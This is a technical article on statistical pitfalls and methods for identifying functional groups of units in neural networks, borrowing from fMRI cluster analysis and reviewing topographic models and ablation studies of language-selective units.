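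It can also produce false positives. Suppose 1,000 units each respond to refusal with a $d$ of 1. Their average follows the labels almost perfectly, so unresponsive units that correlate with it are those that happen to differ between refused and answered prompts. If the algorithm put the 100 best-correlated of 10,000 unresponsive units into a separate cluster, that cluster would score about 27, as it would if the researcher had picked its members by Z-score. The cluster would pass the shuffling test, because the test keeps the groups fixed and so doesn't account for how they were formed. A real algorithm is unlikely to be this extreme, but it could have a milder form of the same bias.

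The simplest solution is to form the groups using ordinary text unrelated to the contrast. Another is to subtract each condition's average from the activations before correlating them. If the noise is normally distributed and equally variable in both conditions, the residuals are independent of the two averages, so the groups contain no information about the difference under test. Groups based on weights don't need either step.

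Benjamini and Heller avoid it by requiring the clusters to come from information outside the tested data. Majer and colleagues did not do this in the investment study. They calculated the correlations between voxels from all 1,400 images, which included the responses to the choices, and tested the resulting clusters on the same images. They scanned in two runs of about 700 images, so they could have clustered the voxels on one run and tested the clusters on the other. They showed that the correlations among three neighbouring voxels stayed stable during the experiment, which suggests that a single run would have given similar clusters, but three voxels is a very small sample. Their simulated checks for false positives took one cluster as given instead of repeating the clustering, so they could not have revealed a bias from that step.

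The bias is probably small in this case. Reversing the sign of every signal in a brain leaves the correlations and the clusters unchanged, but it turns a chance increase into a chance decrease. If the noise is symmetric and there is no true response, the errors in the 19 people have no common direction and tend to cancel in the group analysis. The borders of the responding clusters are less certain, because voxels whose noise happened to follow the choices were more likely to join them. A researcher who studies a single network can't rely on this cancellation.

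### Testing whether two clusters differ

To show that a cluster has a real boundary, a researcher might test whether it differs from a neighbouring cluster. An ordinary test is invalid if it uses the data that formed the clusters, because the algorithm separated them according to differences in those data. For example, if 100 random values from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 are split at the median, the upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. The usual test treats the halves as two groups of 50 fixed in advance, so it uses a standard error of 0.2 for the difference and gives a Z-score of about 8, even though the data contain no real clusters.

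Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same problem when they clustered simulated noise in two dimensions. They also found that splitting the observations doesn't solve it, because the researcher can assign each new observation to a cluster only by looking at its values, which makes the new clusters differ too.

In a network, new prompts solve the problem if the researcher is clustering units, because each unit keeps the cluster it already had. If the researcher is clustering prompts (into two apparent kinds of refusal, say), every new prompt has to be assigned to a cluster, and the problem returns.

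Gao and colleagues solve it with selective inference, which adjusts the p-value for the way the data suggested the hypothesis. For two clusters $\hat C_1$ and $\hat C_2$ with observed centres $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$, the idea is to calculate

$$p = P\big(\lVert \bar X_1 - \bar X_2 \rVert \ge \lVert \bar x_1 - \bar x_2 \rVert \;\big|\; \text{the algorithm finds } \hat C_1 \text{ and } \hat C_2\big)$$

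where the probability assumes that the two true centres are the same. In one of their examples, the observed centres are 4 units apart. If the researcher moves the two clusters together or apart, the algorithm still finds them at any distance of at least 2.8. The p-value is therefore the probability of a distance of at least 4 given that it is at least 2.8, which is much larger than the ordinary probability of a distance of at least 4.

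To make the calculation possible, Gao and colleagues also hold some other aspects of the data fixed, which reduces power somewhat. They assume normal noise that is independent between observations, which would be wrong for network units that share noise. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to correlated observations and features. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) adapts it to *k*-means by considering only datasets that give identical results at every step of the algorithm. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) adds tests for single features, so a researcher who had clustered prompts could find out which units differ between two clusters.

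### What an untrained network can do

A group can pass a valid statistical test and still show nothing about what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the salmon scan by Bennett and others, demonstrates this by replacing all the weights in BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers, so that the network has learned nothing. It then runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network. Some summaries of the resulting activations correlate with whether the review is positive at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier can predict this better than chance.

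The correlations are easier to dismiss than the classifier, because they probably wouldn't remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A random network still preserves some information about its input, and positive reviews contain different words from negative ones. The network's units can therefore respond differently to the two kinds of review, and in a way that would replicate on any number of new reviews.

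A single layer of random units shows why. If unit $j$ computes the weighted sum $w_j^\top x$ of its inputs, its average differs between conditions S and N by

$$w_j^\top(\mu_S - \mu_N)$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_N$ are the average inputs. If the average inputs differ at all, this is almost never exactly zero, so the null hypothesis is false for practically every unit. Suppose the input has 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in all of them, and the two averages are 3 standard deviations apart. A random unit then typically has a $d$ of about 3/64, or 0.05. With 100,000 prompts of each kind, its expected Z-score would be about 10, and no correction for multiple tests would remove it. Shuffling the labels wouldn't help either, since the difference is real. It just isn't a result of training.

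The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If $T$ measures how good the result is and there are $B$ randomised networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. These networks need no training, so most of the computation is running the prompts through them.

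This comparison changed the conclusions of three standard experiments, each with 100 randomised networks. In the first, classifiers used the trained BERT's activations to tell whether film reviews were positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers that used the random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. For identifying parts of speech, only the trained network's middle layers beat the random networks.

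The last experiment used the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first block. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random blocks still explained about 38%. The trained blocks improved slightly on the embeddings. By the last layers they clearly outperformed the random blocks, with a Z-score of about 25, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

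A result that fails to beat a random network can still be real. The outer layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words. Different randomisations also rule out different explanations:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a better result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The conditions differ by more than chance |
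| All weights random | The architecture and the prompts | Training contributed to the result |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The embeddings as well | The trained blocks add to what the embeddings contain |
| One block random | The rest of the network | That block's training matters |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activation vectors | The result depends on these particular units |
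| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by then | Later training contributed |

The rotation is especially relevant to the 131,072 block outputs in Llama. If groups of randomly rotated coordinates separate refused from answered prompts as well as groups of the original coordinates do, the difference is in the block's output as a whole, and there is no reason to attribute it to the units in the original groups.

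For cluster-level testing, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure, including the clustering, on each randomised network. Comparing the best cluster in the trained network with the best cluster in each random one also accounts for the number of clusters. The comparison should use effect sizes, because with enough prompts the random networks will have significant clusters too.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a similar argument about studies of brain networks. It estimates that more than 3,000 studies in a decade may have presented existing knowledge as a new discovery, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that includes the known facts. For a group of units in a neural network, this could mean comparing it with random groups from the same layer whose members have similar average activations.

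Even a good null model can't show that an explanation is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network in which two units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, so two researchers could each identify a different unit and pass the same tests.

### Earlier tests against random circuits

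Before these comparisons with random networks, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits with random parts of the same network. It tested six known circuits. Programmers had built two of them into small networks by hand, and researchers had found the other four in trained networks. Of those four, one completes repeated sequences, another predicts variable names in code documentation, a third works out who received something in a sentence, and the last chooses a year later than a given year.

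Shi and colleagues began with three strict requirements. The circuit alone should perform as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should retain no ability related to the task, and the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. To test the third requirement, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the added connections. Removing a genuine part of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing most of the added connections.

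The two hand-built circuits met all three requirements. The repetition circuit met the last two, the documentation circuit met only the last, and the remaining two circuits met none. A circuit passes when the researchers find no significant fault, so passing is easier with small samples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests for the first two requirements miss a real fault.

They also compared the damage from removing each of the four discovered circuits with the damage from removing 100 random circuits of the same size. When they drew the random circuits only from the rest of the model, all four discovered circuits were significantly more important. When they drew them from the whole model, the documentation circuit was no longer significantly more important. A random circuit drawn this way can include parts of the circuit being tested, so removing it may do similar damage.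 Researchers who compare a cluster with random groups should therefore state whether those groups can contain members of the cluster.

A circuit can outperform random circuits and still contain connections it doesn't need. The circuit for choosing years reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the circuit's connections without making it worse.

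### An order of steps for a network

A researcher who wants to find refusal neurons in one of Llama's hidden layers could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Split the inputs. Set aside ordinary text for the clustering, and divide the labelled prompts into three parts that share no templates or topics. Choose the clustering method, the number of groups and the smallest effect of interest before looking at the results.
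2. Group the neurons by their co-activation on the ordinary text.
3. Summarise each group. Use the first part of the labelled prompts to decide which neurons need their signs reversed, then keep those signs fixed.
4. Test the summaries on the second part, with a correction for the number of groups.
5. Compare the effect sizes with those from randomised networks and from random groups of the same size in the same layer. Each randomised network goes through the same clustering, and the random groups get their signs from the same prompts as the real ones.
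6. Trim the significant groups by testing their neurons individually on the third part. The prompts are new, so ordinary p-values are valid here.

Ablation would come after these steps, to find out whether refusal depends on the remaining neurons.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose the layer's 14,336 neurons form 140 groups of about 100, and one group contains all 30 neurons that respond to refusal, each with a $d$ of 0.15. Splitting 3,000 refused and 3,000 answered prompts into three parts leaves 1,000 of each per part. With a noise correlation of 0.01, the group has an expected Z-score of about 7.1 in step 4, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 3.4 for 140 groups. If no other group passes, trimming then identifies about 16 of the 30 neurons.

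Without grouping, a researcher could test every neuron on all 6,000 prompts. The threshold would rise to about 4.5, but each responding neuron would have an expected score of 5.8, so the test would find about 27 of the 30. Grouping makes the neurons harder to locate when there are this many labelled prompts. With only 300 prompts of each kind, the group's expected score in step 4 would still be about 2.3, compared with about 1.8 for each responding neuron tested on all the prompts, but neither approach would reliably find anything.

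## Networks trained to have a spatial map

Researchers can give a network's units neighbours before training, rather than search for them afterwards. To build such a topographic network, they assign each unit a place on a grid, then train the network to do its task and to make nearby units behave alike. Because the units' positions affect training, every step of the fMRI procedure could apply to it, including spatially constrained clustering.

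Most of the early work was on vision. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* describes TDANNs, a family of image models whose units receive their positions before training begins. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) trained another family of networks on images. The first layer developed smooth maps of edge orientation and the last developed areas that respond to particular categories, both of which are also found in the visual cortex of primates.

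### Rewarding correlated neighbours

In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) extended the TDANN approach to language. TopoLM is a small transformer with 12 blocks. Each block updates the residual stream twice, once from its attention layer and once from its hidden layer. The units are the 784 entries of each update. Rathi and colleagues placed each update's units on their own 28 × 28 grid, which gives 24 grids in all.

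For every pair of units on grid $k$, they calculated the correlation between the two units' activations and the inverse of the distance between their positions. With $\mathbf{r}_k$ as the list of correlations and $\mathbf{d}_k$ as the list of inverse distances, the spatial loss is

$$SL_k = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{r}_k, \mathbf{d}_k)\big)$$

It is 0 if the correlations rise in exact proportion to closeness, and 1 if they fall in exact proportion to it. Training minimises the total

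$$\ell = TL + \sum_k \alpha_k\, SL_k$$

where $TL$ is the task loss, the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of the spatial pressure. Rathi and colleagues used 2.5 on every grid.

Suppose units A, B and C sit in a row. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.7 between B and C, and 0.3 between A and C. The inverse distances for these pairs are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the spatial loss is about 0.01. If we swap B and C along with their weights, the network makes the same predictions, but A is now next to C and two steps from B, and the loss rises to 0.83.

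The loss uses signed correlations, so it encourages neighbouring units to rise and fall together. That should reduce how much their responses cancel in a plain average. But the loss depends only on the pattern of the correlations, not their level. If the three correlations were 0.08, 0.07 and 0.03, the loss would still be 0.01, although the units would be almost uncorrelated.

To save computation, Rathi and colleagues calculated the loss in five random neighbourhoods of each grid at a time, each extending five steps from its centre. They also shuffled the positions separately for each grid. A model they trained without this shuffling reduced the spatial loss by copying one pattern from block to block.

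### Rewarding similar weights, or restricting connections

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, used a loss called TopoLoss, which compares neighbours' weights instead of their activations. In a language model, they arranged the neurons of each hidden layer on a nearly square sheet. Each input to the layer then gives a picture of the sheet, $C_i$, that shows how much weight every neuron gives to input $i$. They blurred each picture by shrinking it threefold in both directions and enlarging it again, which gives $C_i'$. The loss is

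$$\mathcal{L}_{topo} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i \cdot C_i'}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C_i'\rVert}$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures. Each term is the cosine similarity between a picture and its blurred copy. It is close to 1 when blurring barely changes the picture, which happens when neighbouring neurons have similar weights. Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so neurons with similar weights will usually have similar activations too. A factor $\tau$ sets how heavily this loss counts against the task.

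TopoLoss can be applied to hidden neurons, which are better-defined units than the entries of TopoLM's updates. In an image network trained this way, the maps of face and body selectivity were very similar (structural similarity 0.79), while those for faces and scenes tended to be opposites (−0.41). In a language model, neurons that integrate information from similarly far back in the text formed patches.

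*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) describes a way to get a spatial map without adding a loss. An attention layer computes how relevant tokens are to each other by comparing a list of numbers from one token, the query, with a list from another, the key. In a Topoformer, both lists are laid out on grids, and the model compares each entry of the key with the sum of a small patch of the query. The layer's output connections are also local. Nearby units share connections, so they tend to become alike. Each layer has a single attention head, because several heads would break up the map.

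### Measuring how clustered a map is

Moran's *I* measures whether neighbouring points on a map have similar values. If $x_i$ is the value at point $i$, such as a unit's t-value for a contrast, and $\bar x$ is the average over all $N$ points, then

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. On TopoLM's grids, units that touch at a corner count as neighbours. A random arrangement gives a value close to 0. For six points in a row with values 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, the formula gives 0.6. If the values alternate, it gives −1.

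Rathi and colleagues used it on maps of the difference between verbs and nouns. Their control was an identical model trained without the spatial loss. They also calculated the maps after blurring the activations with a bell-shaped kernel two units wide, to imitate how an fMRI voxel pools many neurons.

| Model | Moran's *I* | After fMRI-like blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Control without spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
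| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The same measure gave 0.96 for a group map from the fMRI scans of 22 people.

The comparison without blurring is more informative, because blurring a grid of independent values with a kernel of this width produces a Moran's *I* of about 0.60, the same as the control's blurred score. After blurring, the control, which has no useful map, looks more clustered than TopoLM does before blurring. A researcher who saw only the blurred score might think that the control had verb and noun areas.

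Shared noise can also produce clustering. When Rathi and colleagues gave the Topoformer a set of concrete verbs and nouns, its map had a Moran's *I* of 0.60 before any blurring, yet no unit differed significantly between the two kinds of word. Neighbouring units in a topographic network respond alike even to differences between prompts that are unrelated to the contrast, so if one unit has a high t-value by chance, its neighbours probably will too. Smooth noise causes the same problem for the cluster-extent test in fMRI.

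Rathi and colleagues therefore also calculated Moran's *I* only within patches of significant units. For the first set of verbs and nouns, it was 0.52 for TopoLM and −0.51 for the Topoformer, which had few significant units.

The clustering also depends on the contrast, so a network with a spatial map can form patches for some distinctions and not for others. In TopoLM, the verb–noun map had a Moran's *I* of 0.80 for concrete words, such as "knit" and "rice", but only 0.23 for abstract ones, such as "heal" and "clue". The control scored 0.11 for concrete words and 0.12 for abstract ones. An earlier fMRI study had found a difference between verbs and nouns only for concrete words.

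### Language clusters in TopoLM

To find language clusters, Rathi and colleagues used 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words. They blurred the activations, ran a t-test on every unit, and kept the units significant at an FDR of 0.05 across all layers. On each grid, they started a cluster at the most selective unit and repeatedly added the cluster's most selective neighbour until no significant neighbour was left. They repeated this with the remaining units and discarded clusters of fewer than 10 units.

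Growing clusters this way gives the same patches as marking every significant unit and joining those that touch. This is the first half of a cluster-extent test, but the minimum of 10 units is fixed rather than calculated from the smoothness of the map. Every unit in a cluster has passed its own test, so these clusters don't have the fMRI problem that a large cluster may contain only one active voxel. As in fMRI, though, an FDR of 0.05 for units doesn't guarantee the same rate for clusters.

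A large patch is weak evidence of a map if many units respond. On a large grid where diagonal neighbours count as touching, randomly scattered units join into one huge patch once about 41% of units are significant. With enough sentences, a language contrast could easily reach that share in a network with no spatial organisation. Comparing the patches with those formed after shuffling the units' positions would show whether they are larger than expected by chance.

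Rathi and colleagues then measured the clusters' average absolute activation on new material, including sentences, lists of unconnected words, "Jabberwocky" sentences with made-up content words, and lists of non-words. Most clusters had similar patterns of response, as the language areas of the human brain do. They responded more to sentences than to Jabberwocky or non-words. Unlike the brain areas, they did not respond more to sentences than to unconnected words. The control did not either, so the spatial loss is probably not the cause.

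### One sheet for a whole model

TopoLM has 24 separate maps, so a cluster on one cannot continue on the next. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, put a whole model on a single sheet. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that takes video, sound and text, into a topographic model called Topo-Omni.

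A square matrix $W_l$ inserted after each layer converts the layer's activations into positions on a rectangle of the sheet. A second matrix, the pseudo-inverse of the first, converts them back before the next layer. The rectangles from successive layers lie next to each other, so one direction on the sheet corresponds to depth in the network. The vision and audio parts lie side by side, with the language part above them.

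The matrices started close to the identity, so the model initially worked as before. AlKhamissi and colleagues then trained it with a spatial loss like TopoLM's, calculated over 100 neighbourhoods at a time, some of which crossed borders between layers or between the three parts. To preserve the model's abilities, they also trained it to reproduce the original model's descriptions of 4,364 videos.

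A unit on this sheet is a weighted sum of the layer's original coordinates. If the matrix of weights is invertible, converting the activations to the sheet and back leaves them unchanged. The residual stream's axes are partly arbitrary, and Topo-Omni uses that freedom to choose axes that have neighbours on the sheet. A patch on the sheet therefore corresponds to a group of directions in the residual stream, each of which may involve many of the original coordinates.

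AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the sheet with contrasts from brain imaging. Face-selective units formed patches in the vision part, and speech-selective units did so in the audio part. The language part had patches of units selective for language, arithmetic and understanding other minds. To avoid double dipping, they selected the visual regions using stimuli from one set of scanning runs and measured the regions' responses to stimuli from another. For faces, 339 units had an average selectivity of 0.36 standard deviations, and their response pattern across ten conditions correlated at 0.88 with that of the human face area.

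The selectivity tests treat the 339 units as independent measurements, but the units all belong to one network, and the spatial loss was designed to make neighbouring units alike. The reported p-values are therefore much too small. The error doesn't affect the size of the selectivity or the correlation with the brain.

The control was the same model, fine-tuned on the same videos without the spatial loss. It had a similar number of selective units, of similar strength, but they were scattered across the sheet. Moran's *I* within significant patches was higher in Topo-Omni for every contrast, though the gap was smaller for language, arithmetic and understanding other minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest the gap was smaller because they tested these functions with text but trained the sheet on video and sound.

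The control's units are arranged on the sheet by their arbitrary numbering, so this scatter is unsurprising. The control could still contain groups of similar units that a different layout, or clustering by co-activation, would bring together.

### Driving and suppressing the face units

AlKhamissi and colleagues also intervened on the sheet's activations. For each category, they calculated the average activations for its images minus the average for all other categories. Adding this difference in a set of units pushes their activations towards the category, and subtracting it pushes them away.

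Subtracting the face difference from the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part almost completely stopped the model from identifying faces, but hardly changed its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification nearly intact. Adding the face difference to 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every image. The same procedure for bodies, scenes and objects had similar but much weaker effects.

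Changing the units changes the model's output, so they do more than correlate with faces. But these results don't show that the units need to be close together. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units by ranking their selectivity, and reported the interventions only for Topo-Omni. The control has about as many face-selective units, and suppressing those might work just as well even though they are scattered. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that similar interventions are possible in ordinary networks.

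They argue that the map makes it possible to target interventions spatially, as when surgeons or researchers stimulate one place in the cortex. Location matters with an electrode or a magnetic coil because it can only reach tissue in one place. A program can change any list of units equally easily, so having the units close together has no obvious advantage for a researcher who only wants to control a network.

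### Whether spatial training concentrates the important units

A study of image networks did include ordinary networks in its intervention experiment. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained vision transformers to recognise 100 classes of image. They used three strengths of spatial pressure, $\alpha$, and trained three networks at each. The units were 384 outputs of an attention layer on a 16 × 24 grid. Their penalty was

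$$\alpha\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}}\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights of unit $i$. They call this TopoLoss too, but it differs from the original, which compares the direction of each weight picture with that of its blurred copy and so ignores the overall size of the weights.

For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units most activated by its images. They then copied those units' activations from an image of that class into the network while it processed an image of another class, a technique called activation patching. They measured how much the network's output changed and divided this by the change from patching 16 random units:

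| Spatial pressure | Patching ratio | Mean distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 10.599 | 61.2% |
| Weak ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | 2.27 | 10.525 | 61.4% |
| Strong ($\alpha$ = 1) | 2.79 | 9.948 | 59.6% |

Sixteen units placed at random would be 10.618 steps apart on average, so the selected units in the ordinary networks were as scattered as expected by chance.

The patching ratio rose with the spatial pressure, which suggests that the selected units became more important relative to random ones. Across 60 combinations of class and network, the increase was significant (p < 0.0001), but this overstates the evidence because classes tested in the same network are not independent repetitions of its training. When Ranka and colleagues compared the averages of the three networks at each setting, p was 0.082. All three networks under strong pressure had ratios of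 at least 2.53, so the effect may well be real, but three networks are too few to be confident.

It is even less clear that the important units formed clusters. The selection rule ranked units by activation and did not require them to touch. Under strong pressure, the important units were 6.1% closer together than in the ordinary networks, but their average distance was still 9.948, compared with about 2.1 for a solid 4 × 4 block. Under weak pressure, the patching ratio already rose to 2.27, while the distance did not change significantly (p = 0.66). Most of the increase in the ratio therefore seems to come from something other than proximity.

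The training may have made the most active units even more active. The random units did not have to match the selected ones in activation, and copying larger activations would tend to change the output more. Comparing the selected units with equally active ones would test this.

In a smaller network with four layers, the ratio was 1.19 without spatial pressure, peaked at 1.42 under weak pressure and fell to 1.12 under strong pressure. Ranka and colleagues could not tell why the effect was so weak, because they trained only one four-layer network per setting and these networks differed from the larger ones in width and training time. Individual units in the larger networks did not become more selective for particular classes at any setting.

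### What a map costs

Making neighbours alike restricts what a network can learn, so some loss of performance is likely. The size of the loss varies a great deal:

| Model and measure | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM, validation loss (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM, grammar test (BLiMP) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM, language tasks after further training (GLUE) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
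| Topoformer, language tasks (GLUE) | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Topo-Omni, questions about images, sound and text | 43.70% | 43.78% |
| Vision transformer under strong pressure, accuracy | 61.2% | 59.6% |

TopoLM's higher validation loss means that it typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than the control does. TopoLM may have scored better on GLUE because the spatial loss, which stayed on during the further training, reduced overfitting.

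The Topoformer's control also had one attention head per layer. An ordinary version with several heads scored 78.1, so the full design lowers the score by nearly three points. In a tiny one-layer version, accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 83% to 81% with local queries and to 75% when the output connections were local too.

Deb and colleagues found that the loss in performance depends on how strongly training favours a spatial map. Their image network lost 3% of its performance when its maps were in about the same places as a TDANN's, compared with 6% for the TDANN. The loss was 25% at their strongest setting. Their small language models scored close to the ordinary versions on the grammar test.

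The spatial loss did not measurably reduce Topo-Omni's performance, perhaps because the model was already capable before fine-tuning and its matrices can change the layout without changing the computation. It is also the largest of these language models. But it was fine-tuned on only a few thousand videos, and AlKhamissi and colleagues don't know how the spatial loss would behave in a much longer training run.

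### Is it still the same network?

A spatial map trained into a network describes that network, so finding a refusal patch in a topographic model doesn't show how Llama refuses requests. The patch might exist only because of the spatial loss.

The usual reply is that the topographic model performs as well as the ordinary one. This shows that the map is affordable, but two networks can get the same score by different means. Deb and colleagues provide direct evidence that spatial training changes more than the layout. They measured the effective dimensionality of the activations,

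$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, $D$ is 10. If one component dominates, $D$ is close to 1. Across their image and language models, networks with smoother maps had lower dimensionality, and this was not explained by differences in performance. Rearranging the units of a finished network would leave $D$ exactly the same.

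The topographic language models also tolerated compression better than ordinary models. Shrinking the mapped layers by 80% reduced one model from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million with little loss of performance, particularly when the spatial pressure had been strong. The topographic models therefore stored information differently from ordinary models, even where their test scores were about the same.

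Topo-Omni offers stronger evidence than equal scores that its model and the control are functionally similar. The two models had about the same number of selective units, and their response patterns resembled those of human brain areas about equally closely, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.49. They also predicted brain activity about equally well in 12 visual regions, with differences of at most 0.005. It is plausible that the spatial loss mostly rearranged functions that the model already had. However, these results are averages over many units, and none of them shows that a particular patch has a counterpart in the original model.

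Topo-Omni's design allows a more direct test, because each unit on the sheet is a weighted sum of the model's activations, and a researcher could calculate the same sums from the activations of the original Qwen model. If the sums for the face patch also respond to faces in the original model, and suppressing them stops that model from identifying faces, the patch corresponds to something that existed before the fine-tuning. If not, the fine-tuning probably created or moved it.

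The objection matters less to a developer who intends to use the topographic model, because the map describes the network they will use. The question is then whether the map is useful enough to outweigh the drawbacks of training the model to have one.

### Testing patches the way fMRI does

None of these studies forms clusters first and then tests them, as cluster-level fMRI analysis does. TopoLM and Topo-Omni come closest, because they measure the average response of a region on new material, but both find their regions by testing single units with the contrast. Ranka and colleagues rank units, and the TopoNets and Topoformer studies map the selectivity of single units. Topo-Omni also uses Ward's algorithm, but to group video clips rather than units, and then looks for areas of the human brain that respond to each group.

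The missing experiment would be simple to run on TopoLM. A researcher could use Ward's algorithm to cluster activations from ordinary text, merging only neighbours on the grid, and cut each of the 24 grids into 40 patches of about 20 units. Averaging the units in each patch would give 960 series to test for a difference between sentences and non-words, close to the 1,000 clusters per person in the investment study. With a Bonferroni correction, a patch would need a Z-score of about 3.9, compared with 4.6 for a unit if all 18,816 were tested separately.

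The lower threshold might not be enough to make the patches easier to detect. The spatial loss trains neighbouring units to share all their variation, much of which is noise for any given contrast. If every unit in a patch of 20 responded equally and the noise in each pair had a correlation of 0.3, averaging over the patch would raise the expected Z-score by a factor of 1.7. If only 12 of the 20 responded, there would be almost no gain.

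The map's main advantage is that a patch has a location. A researcher can describe where it is, measure its extent, and check whether it appears in the same place with new prompts. However, these locations apply only to one trained network. TopoLM's loss does not tie a function to a particular part of the grid, and turning a whole grid upside down, along with the matching weights, would leave both the predictions and the spatial loss unchanged. A second training run could therefore put the verb patch somewhere else, so coordinates could not be carried over from one network to another as they can between brains.

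A convincing test would also have to establish the patches' borders, using the correction for distance that Zhi and colleagues applied to the cortex. This correction is at least as necessary for a topographic network, because its training explicitly rewards correlations that fall with distance. If pairs of units within a patch are no more alike than equally distant pairs that straddle its edge, the patch is just part of a smooth map.

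## Whether the units found produce the behaviour

A group of units can pass every statistical test and still have no influence on what the network does. Brain researchers usually can't test whether a cluster influences behaviour, because they can't remove the tissue from a volunteer. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can test this by switching off the units and running the network again, and can restore them afterwards.

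Most of the evidence of this kind comes from the functional localiser, a standard contrast that neuroscientists use to find regions such as a person's language areas before studying them. Brains differ in their layout, so neuroscientists identify these regions by how they respond instead of by fixed coordinates. The method suits language models because their units have no useful coordinates.

### Switching off the language units

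In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units individually, without grouping them, by their t-values for sentences against non-words. They set the top units to zero in ten models and measured performance on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, three times per model.

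Even the smallest ablation of the selected units, 0.125% of a model's total (about 164 of 131,072 in Llama), lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The average score across the ten models fell from 73 to 61, while ablating random units hardly changed it. Ablating 1% of the units left some models unable to produce a sentence. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", but it completed the sentence normally after losing a random 1% of its units.

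At the smallest dose, Gemma-2B's score fell by 24 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by fewer than two. Llama's score fell by 21 points only at the full 1%.

The benchmarks used different material from the contrast, so this result is not circular. But it doesn't show that the units serve only language. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model that produces gibberish fails any task given in words. They therefore could not check whether the model could still reason, as people with damage confined to the language areas largely can.

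### Reasoning and other minds

The same study tried two more localisers. One compared 100 hard arithmetic problems, with numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, with numbers up to 20. The other used the ten stories about false beliefs and the ten about outdated photographs or maps. The benchmarks were multiple-choice mathematics questions (MATH) and questions about where a character will look for an object that someone may have moved (ToMi). Averaging the published scores over the ten models in each experiment gives:

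| Contrast used to choose the units | Intact | Selected 1% off | Random 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and non-words | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Hard and easy arithmetic | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| False beliefs and outdated pictures | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On average, turning off the selected units lowered ToMi scores no more than turning off random ones, but individual models varied widely. Mistral-7B lost 9.5 points with the selected units off and 3.5 with random units off. Qwen2.5-3B lost 3.8 points with the selected units off and 17 with random units off.

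Some of these models had little of the tested ability to begin with. Falcon-7B scored 25% on MATH before any ablation, which is chance for questions with four options. On ToMi, Llama-3.2-3B answered 93% of the questions about true beliefs correctly but only 10% of those about false beliefs, which suggests that it nearly always named the object's real location. Ablating units in such a model can't show which ones it needs to understand a false belief.

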